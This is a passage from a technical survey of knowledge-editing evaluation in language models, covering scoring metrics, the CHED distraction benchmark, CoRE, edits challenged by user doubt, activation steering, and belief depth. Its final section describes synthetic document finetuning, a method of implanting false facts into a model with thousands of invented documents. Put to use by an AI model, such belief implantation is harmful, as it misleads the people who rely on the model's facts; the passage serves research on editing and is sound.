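In free generation the model must continue from its own mistakes, so errors accumulate, as Jung and colleagues also explain. With the instruction, FT-M gets 6.3 percent of positions wrong under teacher forcing and 20.0 percent in free generation, about three times as many. In the same comparison, the number of wrong positions for ROME, MEMIT and WISE grows by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5.

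On bare questions, FT-M makes no mistakes under teacher forcing, so free generation has no errors to compound and doesn't lower the score. The drop from free generation therefore depends on how much the prompt has already disrupted the first few tokens. WISE gets 9.2 percent of positions wrong even on bare questions, and it loses another 14.3 points when it has to generate freely.

Part of this loss may come from correct answers that open with a few extra words, which the match ratio marks down. The match ratio also gives credit to wrong answers. If $E$ is the share of exactly correct answers and $r$ is the average match ratio of the others, the reported score is

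$$M = E + (1-E)\,r .$$

For FT-M with the instruction, free generation and the target's length, $M$ is 80.0 percent and exact match $E$ is 71.8 percent. The answers that fail exact match therefore get about 29 percent of their tokens right on average. For ROME, MEMIT and WISE, the same calculation gives between 24 and 31 percent. Some of these answers are correct and differ from the target only in form, so the judge accepts a few more answers than exact match does. But much of the partial credit goes to wrong answers, such as a right first name with a wrong surname.

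When the instruction is present, replacing the judge with exact match changes any method's score by at most a further 3.3 points. It can matter more on bare questions, where GRACE falls from 99.2 to 90.0 percent, though FT-M stays at 100. Gu and colleagues point out that exact match rejects synonyms and differently formatted answers, so it probably understates success in cases like this.

### Why edited models go on after the answer

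Yang and colleagues looked at what the models wrote between the end of the target and the point where they stopped. They found repetition, irrelevant additions and false statements, and give an example of each:

| Question | Target answer | Output under natural stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics? | Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | The full name, over and over |
| Who was the first lady nominated member of the Rajya Sabha (the upper house of India's parliament)? | Mary Kom | Mary Kom is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics |
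| When does April Fools' Day end at noon? | April 1st | April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd |

All three outputs begin with the target answer and would get full marks if the test cut them off there.

How these methods edit the model probably explains much of this. FT-M and ROME both make the target's tokens more probable, but do little to control what follows them unless the target includes an end marker. An edit that makes "Wilhelm" very likely after the question may still make it likely after "Röntgen". The "Q: ... A:" frame resembles the lists of questions and short answers in ordinary training text, where a line break usually follows the answer. This would explain why the instruction helps most with FT-M, which had 79.8 points to recover.

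A paper can drop teacher forcing and still report near-perfect scores for edits that produce unusable answers. *HoReN* (2026), which presents a retrieval-based method for long sequences of edits, has the model build on its own tokens but fixes the output at the target's length and scores it by the match ratio. In Yang's study, this combination gave FT-M a score of 100 percent on bare questions.

### A failed edit or a failure to stop?

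If a model writes the right name and then keeps going, one can argue that the edit worked and the model only failed to stop. A developer could fix that separately, for example by keeping only the first line of the output or by adding an end marker to the target when making the edit. On this view, scores for output cut off at the target's length better estimate what the methods can do. With the instruction, FT-M would succeed in about 75 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent under natural stopping, and WISE in 48 percent, compared with 11 percent.

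That estimate could be too high or too low. Users don't know the length of the correct answer in advance, so a real cutting rule will sometimes leave in a false addition. Cutting at the target's length can also remove a correct answer that comes after a few extra words. Even if every surplus word were harmless, a quarter of FT-M's edits and nearly all of GRACE's would still fail with an ordinary instruction in front of the question.

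The other view is that an edit must leave the model able to give a normal answer, so any damage counts against the edit. The WILD judge applies this standard, at least to repetition and contradiction. The Mary Kom answer is a less clear case. The sentence moves to another subject, but it contains the target and does not contradict it, so the judge's written rules seem to allow it.

Whether extra text counts as a stopping failure or an editing failure should depend on what it says. Repeating Röntgen's name is a stopping failure, because cutting the repetition would leave a correct answer and lose no information. The April Fools' answer is an editing failure, because the model gives two incompatible dates. Cutting the answer after "April 1st" would raise the score but hide the contradiction, and the model may well give the wrong date when the answer has to be longer than a few words. The edit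 seems to have changed how the answer begins without changing much of what the model says next about the subject.

Yang and colleagues do not count how often each kind occurs, so we can't tell how much of the stopping loss is repetition that a simple rule could remove. They also give no scores for the unedited model in this study. This matters most for the bare question, because even an unedited model may keep writing after it. With an instruction, unedited models pass a similar test on a good share of QAEdit, so they can usually stop. Running the unedited model on facts it already knows, with both prompts, would show how much of the fall to 20.2 percent comes from editing.

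### How the metric changes the ranking of methods

The stopping rule alone changes the order of methods in Yang's study. With bare questions and a judge scoring the answers, FT-M ranks first of the five methods when the output ends at the target's length, but fourth when the model stops by itself. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik found similar reversals in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* when they changed only how they scored the answers.

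They compared MEMIT and LoRA with two editors that work through the prompt. One puts all the edited facts before the question, and the other retrieves the four facts closest to it. For each of four datasets they drew 2,048 examples and made 16 edits at a time. These are the results on CounterFact with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in percent:

| Scoring method | Four retrieved facts | All facts in prompt | MEMIT | LoRA | Unedited |
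|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token matching with teacher forcing | 36.5 | 39.1 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| Target more probable than original answer | 80.0 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Target appears in 20 generated tokens | 50.5 | 51.1 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first when the target only has to be more probable than the original answer, the criterion its developers used for this dataset. It ranks last on token matching and third of four on generated text. The unedited model's score of 61.4 percent under the probability criterion is probably so high because it includes questions about neighbouring subjects, where keeping the old answer is correct. MEMIT's lead under that criterion may therefore come from preserving those answers as well as from making the edits.

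On RippleEdits, the benchmark of follow-on facts by Cohen and colleagues, whether editing seems to help depends on the scoring method. On token matching, GPT-J scores 62.6 percent with all the edited facts in the prompt, compared with 35.3 percent for the unedited model. On generated text, it scores 47.8 percent with the edited facts in the prompt, compared with 54.3 percent for the unedited model.

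Changing the number of simultaneous edits can also reverse a ranking. On MQuAKE, with one edit at a time, GPT-J scores 37.7 percent with the facts in its prompt, 15.3 with LoRA and 14.8 with MEMIT. With 2,048 edits at once, it scores 6.9 percent with the facts in its prompt, 22.2 with LoRA and 11.7 with MEMIT. The prompt can't hold 2,048 facts, and the software cuts off whatever doesn't fit. LoRA's lead at that size is a poor reason to recommend it, because the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 4.1 to 93.1 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

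Searching the output for the target string, as MQuAKE and RippleEdits do, causes errors of its own. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the target was "Rome". The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and, some sentences later, that he was born in Rome, and the search counted the birthplace as a success. In another case, the model correctly began its answer with "Lithium", but the search missed it because of the capital letter and matched a later mention of lithium salts instead.

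Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand. At 24 generated tokens, string matching agreed with the human raters in 88 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. False positives began to increase beyond about 30 tokens, while string matching rarely missed correct answers once the model had generated at least 10. Pohl and colleagues chose 150 of the examples because a match first appeared in the second half of a 64-token output, where accidental matches are likely. The error rate on ordinary examples is therefore probably lower.

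As an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct agreed with the human raters in 90 to 96 percent of cases, slightly more often than string matching did. Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed in only 63 to 76 percent, even though it had the same worked examples as the raters. Replacing string matching with a small judge would therefore have made the scores on these cases much less reliable.

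## A distracting sentence before the prompt: the CHED study

The instruction in the QAEdit study is unrelated to the fact under test. In ordinary use, an edited fact often comes up in the middle of a text or conversation on a related subject, and a related word may bring back the old answer. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested this by putting one sentence before the edit prompt. They used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the bare prompt, 90.9 percent of the edits succeeded. The success rate fell to 72.7 percent after a sentence with a word linked to the original answer, and to 46.4 percent after a sentence that named the original answer. Unlike the prompts in some other studies, these sentences don't question the new answer.

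### Building the sentences

The benchmark, CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset), extends CounterFact. For each edit, Park and colleagues looked up the subject, the original answer and the target answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and collected every entity one link away from any of the three. They found 13.2 million of these entities, which they call hop words. After they removed numbers, addresses, symbols and words already in the edit, 4.3 million remained across 21,782 edits.

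Many hop words are too common to identify a particular fact. "English" appears 10,664 times in the collection, while "Magic Johnson" appears once. In a trial with MEMIT, sentences built around the five most common hop words linked to the original answer did little harm, and 88.0 percent of the edits still succeeded. With the five rarest words, 72.7 percent succeeded.

Park and colleagues then tried six ways of choosing words on 5,000 samples and kept the one that lowered edit success the most when the words were linked to the original answer. This method takes the ten rarest hop words and keeps the five closest in meaning to the entity they are linked to, as measured with BERT, an older language model. With it, 69.1 percent of edits succeeded, only 2.6 points fewer than the 71.7 percent that succeeded with randomly chosen hop words. Almost any linked word seems to work, as long as it is less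 common than "English".

GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each chosen word. Each sentence had to lead smoothly into the edit prompt and leave out the subject and both answers. For comparison, it also wrote sentences that name the subject, the original answer or the target answer.

One of the edits changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. The table gives a CHED sentence of each kind for this edit, and MEMIT's success rates over all 1,000 edits, in percent:

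| What the sentence contains | Example | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (bare prompt, no sentence) | | 90.9 | 86.5 |
| The subject | "Michael Jordan is often regarded as the greatest player in sports history." | 86.4 | 80.1 |
| The original answer | "He started playing basketball in high school, impressing everyone with his talent." | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| The target answer | "Many athletes transition from soccer to other sports when they retire." | 93.6 | 84.0 |
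| A word linked to the subject | "Magic Johnson's impact on the game revolutionized how point guards play today." | 82.2 | 78.0 |
| A word linked to the original answer | "FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play among teams worldwide." | 72.7 | 71.0 |
| A word linked to the target answer | "The football league has been a cornerstone of local entertainment for decades." | 88.0 | 81.6 |

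The three Llama-3 scores for linked words are identical to those from the earlier trial with the rarest words, even though CHED's final words also had to be close in meaning. One of the two tables probably reuses the other's results.

CounterFact's own reworded prompts are about as hard for MEMIT on Llama-3, which scores 73.2 percent on them. Many of these prompts probably open with an irrelevant sentence. Both records that Park and colleagues print in full have one, and in the record for the metal band Anaal Nathrakh it describes someone meeting Mahatma Gandhi in Wardha.

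### What the success criterion lets through and keeps out

An edit succeeds in this study if the model's first 50 generated tokens include the target answer and don't include the original one. Park and colleagues preferred this to CounterFact's original comparison of probabilities, partly because an edited model may write the target and then return to the old answer. After 1,000 edits with MEND, the target was more probable than the original answer on 51.5 percent of bare prompts, which is about chance level, but only 1.8 percent of the outputs met the stricter criterion.

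However, a search for the original answer can't distinguish a return to the old fact from a harmless mention. Park and colleagues print five outputs that count as failures because the original answer appears after the target. In one, the model gives Dutch as Jalil Lespert's mother tongue, as the edit intended, and adds that he also has a good understanding of French. In another, it calls Guillaume Durand a pope, also as intended, and then the bishop of Rome, a title every pope holds. The original answers were "French" and "bishop". Only one of the five outputs clearly contradicts its new answer, by putting Melilla in Europe and then calling it the northernmost city in Africa.

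They don't count how often each kind occurs, but another of their tests gives some idea. When they generated only 10 tokens instead of 50, MEMIT's success rate after a word linked to the original answer was 86.5 percent instead of 72.7. They mention no other difference between the two tests for this condition. An output can pass at 10 tokens and fail at 50 only if it gives the target early and mentions the original answer later. If the edits and sentences were the same in both tests, at least 13.8 percent of all outputs did this, which is about half of the 27.3 percent that failed in the longer test.

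The shorter window could account for the whole gap between 72.7 and 86.5 percent. We can't tell how much the distracting sentence lowers the score within 10 tokens, because Park and colleagues give no score for the bare prompt at that length. MEMIT scored 92.4 percent after random sentences, so the loss is probably closer to 6 points than 18.

Sentences that name the original answer create a further problem, because a model often repeats a word it has just read. The unedited Llama-3 meets the criterion for the false target on 1.3 percent of bare prompts, but on 40.1 percent after a sentence that names the target. Since this model has not been edited, it must be repeating the word from the sentence. An edited model would likewise tend to repeat "basketball" after a sentence about basketball, even in outputs that correctly begin with "soccer". The 46.4 percent is therefore a poor estimate of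 how often the edit survives, and repetition also contributes to the 93.6 percent after a sentence naming the target.

The criterion also allows repetition. Given a prompt about the language Louis Bonaparte spoke, an edited model answered "Dutch" and then repeated "Dutch language" up to the limit. Assuming Dutch was the target, this output passes because it contains the target and never mentions French. The judge in WILD evaluation would reject it. CHED is stricter than WILD about old answers but more lenient about repetition.

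### Random words, random sentences and the user's turn

Any sentence before a prompt might disturb an edit, whatever its topic. To separate this general effect from the effect of related words, Park and colleagues replaced each hop word with a random word and, in another test, the whole sentence with a random one. They ran all three versions both as plain text, with the sentence and edit prompt joined, and in the chat format Llama-3 was trained on. In the chat format, the sentence was the user's message and the edit prompt was the start of the assistant's reply, which the model then continued.

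The table gives the success rates within 10 tokens, in percent, for words linked to the original answer and for their random replacements. JEEP (from *Joint Knowledge Editing*), PMET and EMMET are related to MEMIT, and CoRE is the editor that Park's group designed to resist distraction.

| Method | Plain text: linked word | Plain text: random word | Plain text: random sentence | User's turn: linked word | User's turn: random word | User's turn: random sentence |
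|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.5 | 88.2 | 92.4 | 73.9 | 85.2 | 87.4 |
| JEEP | 62.6 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
| PMET | 66.0 | 69.9 | 71.8 | 54.2 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| EMMET | 93.1 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| CoRE | 93.8 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 84.9 | 90.1 | 92.2 |

In plain text, the related word has little effect within 10 tokens. Compared with a random word, it lowers three of the five scores by at most 3.9 points and slightly raises the other two. This comparison may understate the effect, since the rest of the sentence can still be about the old topic. Compared with a random sentence, the loss is 0 to 5.9 points.

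In the user's turn, every method does worse after the related word than after a random word or a random sentence. MEMIT scores 11.3 points lower than with the random word and 13.5 lower than with the random sentence. This is the study's best evidence that related words interfere with edits, because the effect appears in all five methods and 10 tokens leave little room for a harmless mention of the old answer.

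Park and colleagues suggest that models pay too much attention to what users write because their training rewards them for pleasing users. Their comparison can't show this because the format changes along with the speaker. They describe the plain-text condition as the model's own earlier words, but it has no chat format. A fairer test would put the sentence in the assistant's turn, in the same chat format. Moving a random sentence from plain text into the user's turn lowers MEMIT's score by 5.0 points, while moving a sentence with a related word lowers it by 12.6. Chat formatting may therefore account for part of the drop, but related words clearly do more harm in the user's turn.

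### How close this comes to ordinary use

GPT-4o mini also rated how well each of its own sentences leads into the completed fact, on a scale from 1 to 5. The six kinds of sentence averaged 3.4. Sentences that name the subject scored highest, at 4.57. Those with a word linked to the original answer averaged 3.33, and those with a word linked to the target averaged 2.80. Park and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of fitting rare words into a natural sentence and to the false target, which conflicts with the real facts by design.

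Some of the sentences are odder than these averages suggest. For the edit that moves the metal band Anaal Nathrakh's origins from Birmingham to Philadelphia, one entity linked to Birmingham is a person called Yvonne Mosquito. GPT-4o mini wrote, "Yvonne Mosquito first appeared in various documentaries discussing tropical diseases." Another sentence for the same edit is about the car industry in Changchun, and neither has any obvious connection to the band.

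When Park and colleagues used the hop word alone, MEMIT succeeded in 73.2 percent of cases, almost the same as the 72.7 percent with the full sentence, so awkward wording doesn't cause the drop. A well-written sentence containing the word might do similar harm, but the study had no natural conversations for comparison.

The chat version is no more natural. In Park and colleagues' example, the user says they like the design of their new iPhone case, and the assistant's reply begins "Tim Cook is employed by". A real assistant would be unlikely to reply that way. A user who wanted to know Tim Cook's employer would ask, and that question would be a much stronger cue than a remark about a phone case.

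All the edits are invented, which matters more when other text precedes the prompt than when the prompt stands alone. If the text describes Jordan impressing everyone at basketball in high school, "basketball" is a sensible continuation, because an edit about his profession doesn't change what he did at school. A model that gives this answer may be using the text properly. The edited model also still encodes many true facts about Jordan, and nearly all of them fit the old answer.

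Distracting context should do less harm when an edit corrects a real mistake. Suppose a model wrongly gives Lyon as the birthplace of someone born in Lille. Texts about that person will tend to mention places and people connected with Lille, which is the target answer. On CHED, words linked to the target lowered MEMIT's score by only 2.9 points on Llama-3. The harmful case, in which the surrounding text points to the original answer, should be more common when an edit replaces a fact that has gone out of date, because older documents and users' memories will reflect the old fact. A company that edits a model to record a change of chief executive therefore has more reason to worry about CHED's results than one that is correcting an error.

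### Why a related word might bring back the old answer

Park and colleagues attribute the interference to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it predicts the next one. In their example, an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, and a question about who is in charge of developing the iPhone comes before the prompt about Cook. As the model continues the sentence about Cook, "iPhone" gets more attention than any other word in the question. Reading a prediction from each layer in turn shows "Apple" gradually emerging in the later layers.

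This fits the way MEMIT works. The edit changes what an early layer retrieves for "Tim Cook", but not the model's association between Apple and the iPhone, which is stored under other words. When the text mentions an iPhone, later layers can still use that association to produce the old answer. A random sentence has no such link to the old answer.

To test the idea on more than one example, Park and colleagues counted how often the hop word gets the most attention in its sentence. In unedited Llama-3, words linked to the original answer got the most attention in 61.8 percent of sentences, compared with 21 percent if attention were random. But random words placed in the sentences did so in 40.6 percent, so a large part of the excess over chance is not due to the link. A rare name probably draws attention in a short sentence whatever the topic.

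The results after editing are mixed. Models edited with JEEP and PMET pay the most attention to words linked to the original answer (72.7 and 69.8 percent) and do worst in the 10-token test, as the explanation would predict. But their edits are also weaker on bare prompts, which could by itself account for the low scores. CoRE beats MEMIT by 7.3 points in the 10-token test, yet words linked to the original answer draw the most attention almost as often with CoRE (57.8 percent of sentences) as with MEMIT (59.1 percent). On GPT-J, every editing method lowers attention to the hop words, including those linked to the target. Attention is plausibly part of the cause, but nobody in this study suppressed attention to the related word to check whether the model would then give the edited answer.

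### CoRE, an editor trained against distraction

When MEMIT computes an edit, it puts short texts in front of the prompt, as ROME does. These texts begin with words such as "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE (Context Robust Editing) replaces them with 15 sentences for each edit, five each for the subject, the original answer and the target answer. The optimization therefore has to make the target probable even when the preceding text mentions basketball.

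CoRE also penalizes differences between the model's internal states after different sentences. Park and colleagues had found that a MEMIT edit makes these states vary more from one prefix to another than they did before, and they took this as a sign that the edit was fitting itself to particular contexts. They add to MEMIT's usual loss the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\left\lVert h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\right\rVert^2 .$$

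Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state (the model's internal representation) at layer $\ell$ when the prompt follows sentence $i$, $L$ is the number of layers included, and $D$ is the number of values in each state. The term is zero if every sentence leads to the same state. Fifteen sentences give 105 pairs at each layer, and on Llama-3 the sum covers the 28 layers above the edited one. The weight $\lambda$ has to be small because a larger penalty tends to lower success on bare prompts.

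The success rates on Llama-3 below use the 50-token criterion. The last two columns show how well the model retains facts about neighbouring subjects and its average score on five general tests, including trivia, programming and MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Bare prompt | Word linked to original answer | Original answer named | Neighbouring facts | General ability |
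|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 34.7 | 47.1 |
| CoRE, new sentences only | 92.7 | 80.1 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 47.6 |
| CoRE, with the added loss | 92.4 | 83.1 | 55.4 | 34.8 | 47.6 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 90.5 | 78.0 | 14.7 | 7.4 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 16.6 |

When the distracting sentence contains a word linked to the original answer, CoRE recovers 10.4 of the 18.2 points that MEMIT loses. Most of this gain comes from the new practice sentences, which are easy to add to an existing editor. The loss term on hidden states matters more when the distracting sentence names the original answer. CoRE's practice sentences also name the original answer, so linked words are the fairer test, and the gain there suggests that the edit is more robust in general. The improvement on Mistral is similar, from 71.0 to 79.8 percent.

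EMMET resists distraction far better than CoRE on this model, but it nearly destroys the model's other abilities. Damage to the model also seems to explain why FT-M does well when the distracting sentence names the original answer. Its outputs are about twelve times as repetitive as the unedited model's, and an output that only repeats the target can't contain the old answer. Resistance to context is useful only if the model can still use context for everything else, so CHED scores should be reported alongside measures of repetition and of the model's other abilities.

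CoRE keeps general ability close to MEMIT's level but leaves several problems unsolved. Even with the added loss, 44.6 percent of outputs fail after a sentence that names the original answer, though some of those mentions must be harmless. With a related word in the user's turn, CoRE still scores 7.3 points lower than with a random sentence. It also protects neighbouring facts no better than MEMIT does. On zsRE, where Park and colleagues tested bare questions only, CoRE raises efficacy only from 48.7 to 50.0 percent, so training against distraction does little for edits that fail even without a distracting sentence. The gains also vary by model. On GPT-J, EMMET beats CoRE after all six kinds of sentence, with only a modest drop in general ability.

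### Later work

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing* studies text that interferes with an edited fact. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) studies the reverse problem, where edits interfere with how a model uses documents about unedited facts. It finds that AlphaEdit's good results on ordinary locality tests don't guarantee that the model will still weigh its own memory against a document as it did before editing.

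Few researchers outside the group that made CHED have used it. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) used it to test SUIT, an editor that confines each change to the internal features most relevant to the edit. Averaged over the six kinds of sentence, SUIT scored 93.7 percent, AlphaEdit 91.0 and MEMIT 74.5. After sentences that name the original answer, the scores were 92.0, 88.6 and 73.6 percent.

These last figures are much higher than expected from the earlier study. In the SUIT paper's main experiment on Llama-3, with 1,000 edits in batches of 100, the three editors scored 99.7, 97.3 and 76.2 percent on bare prompts. If the CHED test used the same edited models, naming the original answer lowered MEMIT's score by 2.6 points, compared with 44.5 in the first study, and lowered the two stronger editors' scores by about 8 points each.

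The scoring is the most likely reason. The main experiment uses teacher forcing and requires every token of the target to match, so anything the model would write afterwards doesn't affect the score. Park, Kim and Jo don't specify a criterion for their CHED scores, but if they used this one, an output that starts with "soccer" would count as correct even if the next sentence is about basketball. MEMIT was also already weaker in their set-up, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, the small losses agree with the 10-token results: a related sentence in plain text seldom stops an edited model from starting with the new answer, and the old answer more often returns in the text that follows.

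## Edits under doubt and scrutiny

The sentences in CHED distract a model without disputing the edited fact. But a user who remembers the old fact may say the new answer is wrong. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this. They edited one fact at a time into Llama-2 chat models and then challenged the new answer.

### Two prompts that raise doubt

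Both doubt prompts open with the edited fact, as if someone had just stated it. One edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian, so the prompts begin "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is Russian."

In the plain-doubt prompt, the speaker then objects, "No, It can't be, This contradicts my understanding," says the answer is clearly "something else", and ends with "Rethink and give the correct answer". In the concession prompt, the speaker is "pretty sure" that the language is Persian and asks "Am I right?" This prompt also includes a reply that the model did not write, "Yes! you are right. I apologize for any confusion", followed by a question about what the answer should be.

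Ma and colleagues let the models generate freely and looked for the target answer in the first sentence. They counted a reversion if the original answer appeared, unless it followed a phrase such as "instead of". These are the results for 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, in percent:

| Method | Target answer, bare prompt | Target answer, after doubt | Original answer, after doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
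| ROME | 99.9 | 16.9 | 40.7 |
| MEMIT | 99.9 | 24.2 | 33.9 |
| SERAC (external memory and a second, smaller model) | 100.0 | 9.0 | 40.8 |
| IKE (in-context editing) | 99.7 | 1.3 | 49.3 |
| MEND | 55.6 | 9.8 | 30.6 |
| KN (changes selected neurons) | 2.3 | 0.8 | 49.1 |

IKE still gave the target answer 93.2 percent of the time after a Wikipedia passage about the subject, the best result of the six, but almost never did after an expression of doubt. An in-context edit is only text in the prompt, so later text can easily override it.

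KN hardly changed the model, yet the model gave the original answer in only about half of the cases. The table seems to pool the two prompts, and a model would score close to 50 percent if it repeated the original answer whenever the concession prompt named it and rarely gave it otherwise. Many reversions may therefore be agreement with the prompt rather than recall of the old fact. The tests with Wikipedia passages are better evidence that the old fact survives an edit, because Ma and colleagues removed the original answer from the passages. Models edited with ROME still gave the original answer in 26.3 percent of cases after such a passage.

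The plain-doubt prompt also asks for something other than the target, so a model that follows instructions will probably abandon the edited answer. Showing that edited facts are more fragile than ordinary knowledge would require challenging an unedited model about true facts in the same way. Ma and colleagues show one conversation in which the unedited model kept to the true answer, but they report no rates.

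Most of the edits seem to have remained in the model after it was challenged. On 1,000 CounterFact edits made with ROME, Ma and colleagues had the edited model first work out which question it was being asked and then answer it. Accuracy after doubt rose from 16.9 to 75.5 percent. Scores after doubt were also much higher on the 13-billion-parameter model than on the smaller one, at 44.8 percent for ROME and 58.7 percent for MEMIT.

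### Doubt that builds up in conversation

Ma and colleagues also tested 50 successful MEMIT edits in conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 played the user, asking about related facts and finally asking the edited model to choose between the old answer and the new one. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model identified him as a biologist and contradicted its earlier answer about the book.

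Human annotators found that the model went back to the original answer in 38 percent of the 50 conversations. In another 22 percent, it denied the new answer without settling on either one. The model produced obvious hallucinations in 78 percent of the conversations, such as the statement that the United Kingdom borders China "across the Pacific Ocean". In only four conversations does it seem to have neither rejected the new answer nor obviously hallucinated.

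The reversions are good evidence against the edits, because the model had given the new answer earlier in the same conversation. The hallucination rate is harder to interpret, because Llama-2-7B-chat also hallucinates without edits and GPT-4 had instructions to look for confusion. All 50 edits were false, which favours the old answer, as it does in CHED.

### Well-known facts are harder to change

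Some facts are harder to edit than others. Ma and colleagues measured a fact's popularity by its subject's monthly Wikipedia views, the subject's number of links in Wikidata, and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between the subject and the answer. They then grouped CounterFact edits by each measure.

Success on the edit prompt itself stayed high and declined only slightly as the subject's popularity rose. Success on reworded prompts fell much further, so a reliability score, which covers only the edit prompt, would miss most of the effect. On reworded prompts about the most viewed subjects, ROME scored about 14 points below its average and MEMIT about 11 points below. For the most linked subjects, the gaps were about 21 and 13 points.

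The older benchmarks contain few well-known facts. Their subjects typically get hundreds or thousands of views a month, while those in TriviaQA and Natural Questions get tens of thousands. Without examples in the prompt, the unedited Llama-2-7B-chat completed only 31.8 percent of CounterFact prompts and 20.9 percent of zsRE prompts with the original answer. With examples, the CounterFact figure rose to 57.0 percent. Many edits in these benchmarks therefore replace answers that the model did not reliably produce, and are probably easier to make than corrections to well-known facts.

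### A steering method that passes the doubt prompts

Newer methods can score almost perfectly on the same two prompts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tested MEGA, which changes the model's activations (its internal states) as it answers, without changing its weights. MEGA builds on a method from *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025).

SAKE starts from a set of prompts that the edit should affect, including rewordings and logical consequences. It records the model's last-layer activation at the end of each prompt, then records it again with added text that makes the unedited model give the new answer. A linear map carries the old-answer activations to the new-answer ones:

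$$m(h) = \mu_t + A\,(h - \mu_s), \qquad \text{where } A\,\Sigma_s\,A = \Sigma_t .$$

$\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_s$ are the mean and covariance of the old-answer activations, and $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are those of the new-answer activations. The condition on the symmetric matrix $A$ gives the mapped activations the same covariance as the new-answer activations. A scope detector measures each user prompt's distance from the centre of the stored set, and SAKE applies the map only if that distance is below a chosen threshold. MEGA uses the same detector but applies such maps across a range of middle and late layers, because Cao and colleagues found that attention in those layers does the most to promote the new answer after a successful edit.

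They tested 120 CounterFact edits, each on an otherwise unedited model. The table gives the share of target answers after each doubt prompt, in percent:

| Method | GPT-2 XL, plain doubt | GPT-2 XL, concession | LLaMA2-7B, plain doubt | LLaMA2-7B, concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36 | 7 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 3 | 12 | 54 |
| IKE | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SAKE | 99 | 99 | 92 | 96 |
| MEGA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

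The doubt prompts repeat the edit prompt, so the detector probably detects them easily. The map then pushes the activation towards the target regardless of what the speaker has said. A steered model would presumably ignore a sound objection as readily as a baseless one.

Another reason for caution is that a high score on plain-doubt prompts doesn't require a successful edit. In one trial setting, Cao and colleagues steered only the attention outputs of layers 0 to 25 in GPT-2 XL, using a 128-dimensional summary of the activations. The model gave the target on 15.8 percent of bare prompts but on 100 percent of plain-doubt prompts. The doubt prompts state the target before disputing it, so slight steering may be enough to make the model repeat it.

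A model may be unable to use an edited fact even when the edit survives doubt. Cao and colleagues also tested 120 edits from RippleEdits. With MEGA, LLaMA2-7B gave the new fact in 82 percent of cases, but correctly answered only 7 percent of questions that combined it with another fact about the new answer. For example, after an edit to who someone's sibling is, such a question asks for the new sibling's profession.

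### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training, and measures it in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly about it. Robustness is whether the model maintains the fact under self-scrutiny and direct challenge. The third measure, of internal representations, is whether the model's activations for the implanted claim resemble those for true statements.

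Most of their experiments put one false fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than those in the editing studies above. They used 24 false facts, grouped by how plausible a model would find them:

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days and never imposed the tariffs |
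| Event before the training data end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air, which seals its cracks |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

Each fact comes with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. The Kansas description includes a vote of 52 to 48 percent, followed by a six-week abortion ban. The added detail avoids a common problem with invented edits, which is that they don't specify what else would have to be different. It also makes each edit much larger than the single triple in CounterFact or zsRE.

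### How synthetic document finetuning works

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on thousands of invented texts that take the fact for granted. Slocum and colleagues adapted it from an earlier pipeline that researchers at Anthropic published in April 2025. The steps are:

1. A language model reads the description of the invented world and lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
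2. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them in full, and then criticizes and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short tag at the start of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. They finetune the model with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. As in ordinary pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token, but the tag itself doesn't count towards the loss.

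Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to mention the fact in answers on distantly related subjects. In one printed example, a model trained on a false story about the drug Relyvrio mentions the drug in its advice on a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The two measures make such mentions less common but don't eliminate them.

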